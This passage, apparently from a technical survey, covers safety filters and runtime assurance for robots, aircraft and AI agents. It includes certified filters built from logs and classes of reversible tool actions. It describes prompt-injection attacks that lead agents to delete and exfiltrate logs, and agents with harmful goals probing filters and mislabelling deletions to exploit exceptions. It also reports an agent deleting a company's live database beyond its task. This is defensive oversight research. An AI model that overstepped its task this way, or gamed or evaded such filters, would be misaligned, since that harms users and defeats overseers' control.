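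While the model is right, the choice of $\alpha$ affects only performance. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested what happens when the model is wrong. They simulated a small racing car on tracks with sharper corners than its neural-network policy had been trained on. Without a filter, the car crashed in 45 of 60 laps. They compared a cautious barrier filter, which let the car use up at most 8 per cent of its remaining margin in each step, with a permissive one that allowed 55 per cent. The car did not crash in 60 laps with either filter. But when they reduced the tyres' grip by more than 40 per cent without updating the filters, the car crashed in ten of 60 laps with the permissive filter and completed all 60 with the cautious one. Neither filter had a guarantee in those conditions, but the cautious one happened to leave enough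 margin.

Borquez and Fisac also tried a filter that became more cautious when the policy's inputs looked unfamiliar. It completed every lap in both conditions and was slightly faster than the cautious filter. The measure of unfamiliarity did not use the policy's internals and could not detect the loss of grip, but it helped because the corners where the car was likely to slide were also unlike those in training. When the filter assumed the correct grip, a misleading measure could not have made the car unsafe, because every setting the filter could use was safe.

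### Verified neural certificates

A neural network can represent the boundary of a safe set without a grid, but a trained network may get parts of the boundary wrong. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* combines training with an exhaustive check. The network gives each state a number, and the states with a number of zero or less form the proposed safe set. A separate program, the verifier, then tries to prove that this set contains no harmful state and that the fallback never leaves it, which are the two properties the induction requires.

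If the verifier finds a counterexample, training resumes with that state added. Earlier work searched for counterexamples one at a time near known states, and often missed whole regions of errors. The new method maps these regions approximately and draws many training examples from them. The map only guides training, so a gap in it can't make the final proof wrong.

The method worked on five systems with two to six state variables. For the six-variable robot arm, the verified set covered about 70 per cent of the states from which the fallback stayed safe in simulation, compared with 49 per cent for the earlier method. The average computing time fell from over two hours to about half an hour. For a cart balancing a pole, both methods covered only about 45 per cent. A filter built on that set would be safe if the model were right, but it would override the policy in many situations where there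 was no danger.

In simulations of a small racing car with randomly placed obstacles, the ordinary controller crashed in all five runs and the fallback alone crashed in four. Combining them through the filter produced no crashes, although the filter intervened in 58 per cent of steps on average. The fallback only has to keep the car safe when it takes over inside the verified set. It may fail if the filter hands over control after the car has left that set.

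These certificates extend reachability analysis to some systems that would need a very large grid, but six variables are far fewer than the F-16 model's 16. The proof is also about a learned approximation of how the system behaves under the fallback, so it applies to the real system only if that approximation is exact or the verifier includes a margin for its errors.

### Black-Box Simplex

Instead of computing the whole safe set, a filter can check one escape plan at a time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, propose a version of Simplex in which the fallback is unverified too. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, such as robots and aircraft.) It uses no information about the inner workings of either controller. At each step:

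1. The primary controller proposes an action.
2. A backup planner proposes a plan that begins with that action and ends somewhere the system can safely remain, such as a car parked at the side of the road.
3. A decision module uses the environment model to check that the whole plan is safe under every possible disturbance. If it is, the module stores the plan in place of the old one.
4. The module carries out the next action of whichever plan is now stored.

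If the new plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the old plan. The proof is another induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, the module replaces it only with another safe plan, and after each step of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe. So the system stays safe even if both controllers fail. The overseer has to supply one safe plan for the starting state, which is usually much easier than proving that a fallback works from every state the system might reach. But the decision module and the environment model must still be correct.

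A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which shows that the primary controller stays in control throughout if each of its actions leaves some safe plan available, the planner always finds one, and the module accepts every safe plan.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* (Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues) extends the work and reports two sets of simulations. In the first, robots start around a circle and cross to the opposite side without colliding. In a run with seven robots, the backup planner produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The module rejected it, and all seven robots reached safety by following the previous plan. In a run with 12, the module rejected ten plans and every robot still reached its target. The smallest distance between any two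 robots was 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

Crowding made the filter much less useful. When the module rejected a plan, it switched every robot to the old one, even if only two were in danger. In repeated tests with 13 or more robots, no robot reached its target. Sheikhi and colleagues then let the module switch robots one at a time until the combined plan was safe. With this change, about 94 per cent of robots reached their targets in tests with 13 robots, and about 59 per cent did in tests with 16.

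The second set of simulations used groups of F-16s flying towards one another. The backup planner relied on neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. When these networks controlled three aircraft directly, two of the aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other, although the standard limit for a near collision is 500. With Black-Box Simplex and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, which together have 240 state variables, the networks alone caused a collision. With the filter, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart and circled in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. In a test with seven aircraft, changing the required distance meant changing one number in the module, with no retraining.

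No grid could cover 240 variables, but simulating one plan for 15 aircraft is practical, and the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Uncertainty makes the check harder, because the module must then follow every state the system might reach. For seven robots with uncertain positions and speeds, this took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. Sheikhi and colleagues warn that for other systems the check may often run out of time, which would leave the system following old plans. Their aircraft behaved exactly as the decision module's model predicted, so the tests are good evidence for the logic of the design but weak evidence of how well it copes with a wrong model.

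### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a Simplex filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16s since 2014. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, often because the pilot is unconscious or disoriented. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

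Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now, and compares it with a terrain map. If the path would come within a buffer distance of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from training.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and levelled it out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had no information about the pilot's condition and needed only the aircraft's state, a terrain map and a prediction of the recovery.

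In the latest count, Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, credited Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2 December 2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives the same figures. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page, which is probably older, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The F-35 has used the system since 2019. Israel plans to install it on its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the U.S. Navy will add it to two more types of aircraft.

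These counts leave out the crashes the system failed to prevent, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain, but that figure describes the system's capability, not its measured record.

The designers also ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot, because a single unnecessary intervention might have led pilots to switch the system off. To find out when pilots would welcome an intervention, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. Under the resulting rule, the system would intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would be too late. Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed.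 It therefore protects the aircraft in most situations, but does not guarantee protection under every policy a pilot might follow.

### What carries over to software agents

The induction applies unchanged to software. A state can be a bank balance or a set of files, and stopping is often a better fallback than any available to an aircraft. Many software actions also have no equivalent of a braking distance, so a filter can block a file deletion at the last moment. Exceptions include a batch job that keeps sending emails after the agent has stopped.

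The environment model is much harder to obtain. An aircraft follows physical laws that engineers have measured for decades, and the terrain is fixed. No similar equations predict what a supplier's website will do with an order or how a customer will react to an email. If the overseer includes every possible response in $W$, the filter may have to block almost everything. A complete list of responses is more realistic for a database the company runs itself.

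Barrier functions transfer less well than the one-step check because they depend on a margin that shrinks gradually, such as the distance to a wall. A spending limit has such a margin, but a confidential file does not, because one message can expose all of it.

The policies differ too. Pilots do not want to hit the ground, so Auto GCAS rarely has to act, and pilots have no reason to look for gaps in the terrain map. An AI agent with a harmful goal might test its filter at every step, look for states in which the model is wrong, and exploit exceptions. A pilot will not pretend to land to disable the system, but an overseer who exempts "routine maintenance" from a rule against deleting files should expect the agent to label a deletion as maintenance.

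Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to increase confidence in a system, not to replace all confidence in its primary controller. Consequence-only oversight relies more heavily on the filter, so the filter needs a more complete model of its environment than one on an aircraft with a trained pilot. Nobody has written such a model for most software tools, so the overseer has to estimate from logs what each action can do and how often.

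## Certify a filter from logs when probabilities are unknown

Companies that run AI agents usually log every tool call and its result. An overseer can use these logs to estimate the probabilities in the worst-case calculation. But estimates from a limited number of calls are never exact, and the logs contain little data on actions that past agents avoided. Baheri and Wei designed their method to allow for both problems. It produces a filter and a certificate that gives an upper bound on the chance of harm during one task, whatever policy runs behind the filter.

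### From transcripts to a table

The overseer first chooses the yes-or-no facts, called predicates, that summarise the state. In the file system there are four: whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has issued a destructive call. Four predicates give 16 states, and combining these with six tools gives 96 pairs of state and action. Each log entry records a pair and the state that followed.

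The certificate rests on four assumptions:

1. The predicates suffice. Once the state and the action are known, nothing else in the transcript affects the probabilities of the next state. If confirmations expire after an hour, "has confirmation" is not enough, because the same write may succeed early in a task and fail later.
2. Harm is permanent. Once the harm has happened, no later action makes the state count as safe again. The overseer can ensure this with a predicate that switches on when the harm happens and never switches off.
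3. Stopping is always safe. HALT works from every state in which the harm has not yet happened. This would be false for an agent that had deleted customer records from one system and not yet copied them into another.
4. The environment responds alike to every policy, which becomes harder to believe as agents grow more capable.

The overseer must also list every state that could follow each pair. A call to delete a file might remove it, return an error, or time out after removing it. Logs cannot supply this list, because an outcome that has never occurred may still be possible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a common workaround, which assumes that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. Enough observations can then rule out a missing outcome with high confidence. But to cover a harm that happens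 once in a million calls, the assumed minimum must be at least that low, which requires very many observations.

### How far the logs can be from the truth

The usual formulas for sampling error assume that the number of samples was fixed in advance. Agents' logs break this assumption because, for example, an agent that retries a tool until it works produces more entries when the tool fails more often. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number of samples for each pair before looking at any logs, then use the first samples up to that number and discard the rest. If a pair has too few, they treat its probabilities as completely unknown, so any mixture of its listed outcomes is possible. For logs that already exist, they recommend other statistical methods, because an overseer who has seen the counts can no longer choose the number independently.

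For a pair with $n$ samples and $k \ge 2$ listed outcomes, the confidence radius is

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}},$$

where $R$ is the number of pairs and $1-\delta$ is the confidence. To measure how far the true probabilities are from the observed frequencies, add up the differences for all outcomes, ignoring their signs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this total is no more than $\beta$ for every pair at once. Requiring all the pairs to be right together is what brings $R$ into the formula.

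With two outcomes, 200 pairs, 95 per cent confidence and 672 samples, the number Baheri and Wei used for each pair in one experiment,

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{672}\,\ln\frac{2 \times 200}{0.05}} \approx 0.16.$$

One outcome loses whatever probability the other gains, so at most half the radius, about 8.2 percentage points, can move between them. Even if none of the 672 calls caused harm, the worst-case chance of harm on the next one is about 8.2 per cent. If the agent could make that call ten times in a task, the worst-case chance of at least one harm would be about 57 per cent.

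### The worst case over policies and probabilities

With known probabilities, the recursion took the worst permitted action at each step. Now it also takes the worst probabilities that the logs leave open:

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\ \max_{q \in C(s,a)} \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

Here $C(s,a)$ contains every set of probabilities for the listed outcomes that lies within $\beta$ of the observed frequencies. As before, the value is 1 if the harm has happened and 0 if the agent has safely halted. A computer finds the worst $q$ by moving as much probability as $\beta$ allows from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous.

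Suppose a call succeeded 650 times out of 672 and returned an error the other 22 times. The chance of later harm is at most 1 per cent after a success and 10 per cent after an error. The observed frequencies give a risk of about 1.3 per cent. Moving 8.2 percentage points of probability from success to error raises the risk to about 2 per cent, and the certificate uses this higher figure.

Baheri and Wei prove that, under the four assumptions and with complete lists of outcomes, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the logs, every policy behind the filter has at most a $\bar V_k(s)$ chance of causing harm within $k$ actions. The only new step in the proof is that if the true probabilities for every pair lie in $C(s,a)$, the worst probabilities in that set are at least as bad as the true ones, so each step of the recursion never understates the risk.

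The 95 per cent refers to random variation in the logs, not to the agent's behaviour. If many overseers followed the procedure, on average at most one in 20 would have logs misleading enough to break the guarantee. For the rest, the limit would hold for all policies and all filters at once, so an overseer can use the same logs to choose a filter and to certify it.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses logs to estimate how often a particular agent moves from one state to another. In its household example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases. The method needs no access to the agent's internals, but that frequency depends on the agent's choices as well as on how the kitchen works, so an agent with a different policy needs a new model.

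### Choosing which actions to block

A filter that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero, so some filter always meets the limit, but finding a useful one is harder. Baheri and Wei start by permitting everything. While the certified risk is too high, they block one action in one state at a time, choosing the block that reduces risk most for the least loss of usefulness. They measure an action's usefulness by how often a reference policy that is trying to complete the task would take it. Minimising the number of blocked actions would work badly, because the fewest blocks that make the starting state safe often leave the agent confined. They also favour blocks that leave the goal within reach. The procedure may not find the least restrictive filter.

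Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their filter can admit every policy that is safe under all the probabilities the data have not ruled out. It does this by restricting how likely the agent is to choose each action, but an overseer who sees only one proposal at a time does not know those likelihoods. A fixed table of permitted actions is cruder, but it works with a rented language model.

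### A grid with known risks

Baheri and Wei first tested their method on a problem whose right answer they could calculate. An agent crosses a seven-by-seven grid whose nine middle cells are harmful. It has 16 steps, and each move slips with probability 0.16. Without a filter, the worst policy reaches the harmful cells almost every time.

From 12,000 logged runs, they built a filter with a certified risk of 0.072, within their limit of 0.10. The true worst-case risk was 0.009. An adversary playing the worst permitted policy reached the block in 1 per cent of 40,000 runs, close to the true figure. They then built a filter from each of 200 new sets of logs, 100 with 12,000 runs each and 100 with 2,500. The true risk was below the certified risk for all 200 filters.

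The certified bound on risk was valid but about eight times too high, and this caution led the filter to block 50.5 per cent of the pairs. It would have blocked 25.5 per cent if Baheri and Wei could have used all their samples instead of discarding the surplus. More logs also lower the bound. For the same filter, the certified risk was 0.189 with 3,000 runs and 0.023 with 120,000.

### A hazard that is missing from the logs

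The file-system logs, which contain neither route to harm, were a harder test. Baheri and Wei built five filters from them:

| How the filter was built | Certified risk | Chance of harm with an adversary | Pairs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat estimated probabilities as exact | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Certify only the agent that made the logs | 0, for that agent | 1 | 0% |
| Block pairs seen fewer than ten times | None | 0 | 80.2% |
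| Use Bayesian estimates | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Use Baheri and Wei's confidence sets | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

The first filter failed because it assigned zero probability to unseen hazards. Baheri and Wei's filter treated unseen actions as completely uncertain and blocked those that could lead to harm. The scripted agent completed about 99 per cent of its tasks with any of the five filters, so testing with that agent alone would not have revealed that two of them were useless against an adversary.

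Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulated environments such as a Pacman game. With small or moderate samples, filters that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the required level of safety. Filters that allowed for sampling error met it, but sometimes there were too few samples to build one.

Baheri and Wei conclude that the logs need to cover normal operation but not the hazards. The overseer still has to know about the hazards, because the filter blocks an unseen action only if harm can follow from the outcomes listed for that action. The logs provide evidence for allowing other actions.

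The experiment with seven controllers also included attacked runs, in which a file contained a hidden instruction to delete logs and email them out. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, caused harm only when attacked. With its random setting at zero, it caused harm in 31 of 39 attacked runs without the filter and in none with it.

None of the seven controllers caused harm in 1,050 filtered runs. If their average rate of harm were $p$, the chance of seeing no harm would be at most $(1-p)^{1050}$, which falls below 5 per cent once $p$ exceeds 0.29 per cent. So the runs alone bound the average rate at 0.29 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound does not depend on the theorem's assumptions, but it applies only to these controllers, in this sandbox, with this frequency of attacks.

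### When the predicates leave something out

No short list of facts will predict a real system perfectly. Baheri and Wei therefore prove what happens when the probabilities after a given state and action still depend somewhat on earlier history. Let $\eta$ be the largest total difference between the next-state probabilities after any two histories that the predicates treat as the same. Over a task of $T$ steps, the certified risk rises by at most

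$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\eta.$$

An $\eta$ of 0.01 shifts the result of each call by only half a percentage point, but over ten steps the increase can be 0.05, which would use up an entire 5 per cent risk budget.

Baheri and Wei also devised a test for missing predicates. It takes cases with the same state and action and compares what happened next when the agent had come from different previous states. In the sandbox, none of the 15 pairs with enough data showed a significant difference. When they removed the confirmation predicate, four of seven pairs did.

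The test is far too coarse to establish an $\eta$ of 0.01. The largest difference it measured in the intact sandbox was 0.08, and shuffled data could produce differences of up to about 0.20 by chance. An $\eta$ of 0.08 would allow an increase of 0.4 over ten steps. The measurement can't rule out an $\eta$ that large, though it doesn't show that $\eta$ is that large. The test also covers only pairs that past agents visited, and it misses any influence from further back than one state. When Baheri and Wei added the previous action to the comparison, they had too little data to test any pair on the grid.

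The test can therefore refute a set of predicates but never certify one. An overseer who adds a predicate after a failed test should certify the new version on fresh logs, because the theorem does not cover predicates chosen using the same data.

The increase of $T\eta/2$ is an upper limit. The actual increase is zero if the filter has blocked every listed route to harm, because changing the probabilities of the remaining outcomes cannot make harm possible. Errors in the probabilities then don't affect the certificate, but it still depends on the lists being complete.

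### Why very low limits require blocking

Suppose an overseer wants to permit an action that has a harmless outcome and a harmful one, and to prove from logs that its risk is at most one in a million. With 200 pairs and 95 per cent confidence, half the radius must shrink to $10^{-6}$, which requires

$$n = \frac{2\ln 8000}{(2\times10^{-6})^2} \approx 4.5 \text{ trillion samples}.$$

A formula designed for rare outcomes needs far fewer. If the harm has probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ calls is $(1-p)^n$. Requiring this to be at most $0.05/200$ gives

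$$n \approx \frac{\ln(200/0.05)}{10^{-6}} \approx 8.3 \text{ million samples},$$

all of them harmless. The intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use have a similar advantage. With 672 harmless samples, the rare-outcome formula limits the risk of one call to about 1.2 per cent, compared with 8.2 per cent from Baheri and Wei's radius.

Even 8.3 million samples is more than most deployments could collect. A company that made 10,000 such calls a day would need over two years, and the tool would have to behave the same way throughout. With the wider radius, the company would need more than a million years. It would also have to take the risky action millions of times to show it was safe. A simulator could produce the samples faster, but they would be valid only for harms it reproduces with the right probability.

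If the filter blocks every listed route to harm, the certified risk is zero even without any logged samples. Logs are therefore most useful for deciding which routes to leave open when a risk of a few per cent per task is acceptable. That much risk is rarely acceptable for serious harms, especially as it accumulates over many tasks.

### The cost in completed work

Blocking an agent's calls can make it useless, but it can also help it complete more tasks. In Baheri and Wei's sandbox, one version of the 3-billion-parameter model completed 3.3 per cent of its tasks without the filter and 38.7 per cent with it. The model tended to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the filter blocked that call and prompted the model again, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. It had the chance to recover because the filter halted the task only after four refusals in a row,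 not after the first.

Wang and colleagues compared a warning with a halt in simulated household tasks. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agent completed about 80 per cent as many tasks as before. Halting the agent under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent but left it completing fewer tasks than the warning did. A warning cannot support a certificate, because the agent may ignore it. A filter that blocks the action and returns the reason keeps the guarantee and lets the agent try again.

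In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested fixed checks in a simulated airline's customer service. Four checks on proposed database changes raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. The gain was almost the same with new random seeds. The airline's tools accepted any well-formed request, even one that broke company policy, so a forbidden cancellation could ruin a task without producing an error. In a retail test whose tools already refused requests that broke policy, the checks brought no gain.

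The checks differed widely in accuracy. One blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly, and accounted for most of the improvement. Another, on baggage, was right in only two of its 42 blocks. Reddy and colleagues also let a request through whenever a check crashed. That avoids mistaken blocks but would invalidate a certificate, which requires the filter to refuse whatever it cannot check.

The survey by Dantas and colleagues is more pessimistic. It lists "enforcement reduces" safe success among the field's main claims, although it rates the evidence as very uncertain. The claim rests on *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the study of transaction agents that rarely finished a task safely even when a verifier blocked most unsafe actions. Its results do not support the claim. Safe success ranged from 0 to 2.6 per cent with no verifier and from 0 to 4.7 per cent with a verifier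 that had the policy rules. By this standard, the two small models failed almost every task even without a verifier.

The verifier in that study was also much weaker than a certified filter. It was the same language model as the agent, and after three refusals in one turn it accepted the agent's last proposal. The results support the claim that such models rarely recover from a refusal more strongly than the claim that blocking makes them worse. The full setup, which also included a planning stage, used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

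Filters can also reduce how many tasks stronger models complete. In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks. It completed 46.5 per cent without breaking a rule when it had no guardrail, between 29.8 and 38.6 per cent with each of three existing guardrails, and 90.4 per cent with their own system, Soteria. Before the agent acts, Soteria has a language model write a plan, and a program tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. If a monitor later blocks a call, the agent can check the plan's remaining steps for a permitted way forward.

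He and colleagues recorded no violations with Soteria across 207 tasks and four models. This is expected, because the monitor enforced the same written rules that they used to count violations, and they corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. The gain in completed tasks is more informative, but Soteria also raised the average cost of a retail task for Claude Opus 4.6 from 37 to 64 cents.

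An overseer cannot predict these gains or losses from the logs. Ray points out that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, records made without the filter may not show how often the filter will miss violations or block legitimate work. The 3-billion-parameter model's logs would have contained almost no completed tasks and no sign that the model would go back for confirmation after a refusal. A certificate that covers every policy remains valid when the agent changes its behaviour in this way, but the overseer has to measure completed work with the filter running, and measure it again for each new model.

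## Check which actions can be undone

A filter has to recognise a harmful action before it takes effect, but filtering is easier if someone can reverse the action afterwards. Suppose an agent tidies a company's shared files, and deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 48 hours. It would be difficult to judge in advance whether each deletion is sensible. The filter can instead allow every deletion and block only attempts to empty the bin, provided someone notices any wrong deletion and restores the file in that time.

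Restoring the file then becomes part of the fallback, so the safe set grows to include states in which the agent has deleted the wrong file. The overseer would also redefine the harm as a wrong deletion that nobody reverses in time, because a certificate treats harm as permanent.

The undo window has to be long enough for someone to notice the mistake and reverse it. If an agent deletes a folder at 6 p.m. on Friday and staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, a 48-hour window will already have closed.

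An overseer should not expect an agent to notice its own mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 31 per cent of runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes and recover. But it suggests that a separate checker would often have had enough evidence to step in. Restoring the agents' own saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

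### Restoring, compensating and hiding

People use "undo" for several things. Restoration puts back exactly what was there before, such as the previous version of a document. Compensation makes up for an effect without removing all of it. For example, a refund returns a customer's money but not the overdraft fee they may already have paid. Deleting a public message only removes it from view, because the people who read it still know what it said.

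Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exact restoration:

1. An accessible version history, or a copy made before the action, records the earlier state in full.
2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An agent that changes a supplier's bank details might meet only the first two. The log holds the old account number and the agent can put it back, but by then the bank may have sent a payment to the new one.

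When oversight only bounds consequences, the undo must work whatever policy the agent follows. An agent with a harmful goal will not reverse its own action and may try to destroy the saved copy of the earlier state. The overseer therefore needs separate authority to restore that state, and the agent must have no way to delete the copy or shorten the time in which the action can be undone.

### The PocketOS deletion

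PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, kept its database with the cloud provider Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its backups with a single call. The agent had been working in a test environment and went beyond its task. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes a post by the founder, Jeremy Crane, saying that the deletion took about nine seconds.

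PocketOS had backups, but the agent's call affected them too. Abdelwahab explains for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deleting a storage volume also triggered the deletion of its backups, so they looked unavailable to the customer. Railway keeps further copies at another site in case of disasters. Its chief executive told ABC News that the company restored the data within 30 minutes of contact with Crane, but by then PocketOS had been without it for more than a day.

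The deletion therefore failed two of the three requirements. PocketOS could not restore the data without Railway's help, and the deletion had already affected outsiders, because some rental companies could not find records for people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS could not have counted on Railway's help. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, that the same call deletes data immediately and permanently.

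Whether a deletion could be undone also depended on how the customer made it. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. An overseer who had tested only the dashboard would have wrongly concluded that the agent's deletions were reversible. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour window for both methods. The company now delays the deletion of backups as well.

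### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes. They also compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools.

| Class | What it covers | Suggested policy | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act alone | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The three requirements hold | Act, then notify | 31 |
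| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also changes to access, availability or physical state | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction and anything else nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone | 115 |

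A call takes the class of its least reversible effect, so a call that updates a record and emails the change to a customer is irreversible (R4). Any call the classifier does not recognise also goes into R4. A rule can lower the class for particular arguments only if it exactly describes a safe form of the call. Checking that a database query begins with "SELECT" is not enough, because such queries usually only read data but can also call functions that change it.

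The registry lists 115 of the 203 tools that change anything as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. If that is roughly right, undoing actions can reduce a filter's work by only a small part.

The labels are drafts, though, and Waghmare and Sufi produced them with AI assistance. Sufi, the only reviewer, then rated 148 of the tools. An AI had proposed 139 of these ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Of the 31 tools labeled restorable in the registry, Sufi agreed about one and judged the other 30 harder to undo. Some of these disagreements are about whether an incidental notification counts as disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi do not present the match rate as a measure of accuracy, but it gives an overseer good reason to test every claim that a tool is restorable.

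Tool providers can also label their own tools as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes, the results differed from the registry for 118 of 481 comparable tools. Ten tools listed as irreversible in the registry were classed as having no effect. Under the protocol's specification, users should not trust such labels unless they trust the provider.

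### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two public benchmarks. Attackers had planted instructions in 949 of the runs and achieved their goal in 47. In 29 of those 47, Waghmare and Sufi could link the attacker's success to a particular action. Their filter would have paused all 29 actions for approval. A simpler rule requiring approval for every action that writes data would have paused 18 of them.

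Once the agent has read data in a session, the filter treats any call that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the overseer has approved every destination. This resembles Schneider's ban on sending after reading a file. All 11 extra catches came from counting fetching a web page as a possible disclosure, since a request can carry information to whoever runs the site. When Waghmare and Sufi treated fetching a page as ordinary reading, the filter caught 18, the same as the simpler rule. The result therefore supports a broad definition of disclosure more than it supports the five-way division.

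There are also only 29 cases, so a filter that missed up to about 10 per cent of such actions could have caught them all, even if they were a random sample. They were not random, because Waghmare and Sufi had to leave out the 18 successful attacks that they could not link to an action.

The classes did not save approvers any work. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the filter would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. Of the 770 runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have needed no approval. A replay also can't show whether people would have refused the right requests, or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

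### Restoring a file over a colleague's work

Restoring an earlier state can itself cause damage. In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a text file, followed by a colleague's edit, and then tried to undo the agent's. Restoring a snapshot of the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. A more careful method restored the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. A third method compared versions of the file to remove only the agent's edit. It succeeded when the two edits were in separate paragraphs and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

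They found the same problem in a database. The agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted the other person's row. In Git, which programmers use to store versions of their files, a colleague saved a new version after the agent's. Stepping back one version then removed the colleague's version from the current branch and left the agent's in place. A test of an undo therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived.

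Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the surrounding software. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple form, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All these tests used a few hand-picked cases with no simultaneous edits, so they show how an undo can fail but not how often it does.

### From learned resets to transactions

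The idea of a reversible action is much older than tool-using agents. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state (Kang, Cho and colleagues, *POLAR*, 2026). Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, later tried to make agents avoid irreversible actions. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2017) used learned reset policies to keep agents out of states they could not reliably leave. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2021) estimated reversibility from the order of events. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible step probably separates them.

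These methods mostly guide the agent's own choices, so they offer little protection against a different policy. Databases have undo mechanisms that work outside the program using them. One of these is the saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies to agents. A saga splits a long task into small transactions and pairs each with an operation that compensates for it. If the third step of a travel booking fails, the system cancels the second and then the first.

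A saga can't compensate for a sent email, so *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles each action according to its class. It makes a refundable hotel booking immediately and cancels it if the task fails. It holds back a confirmation email, tells the agent the email is queued, and sends it only when the whole task is ready to complete. Like Ligatti and colleagues' edit automaton, the system can't help when the agent needs a reply to continue.

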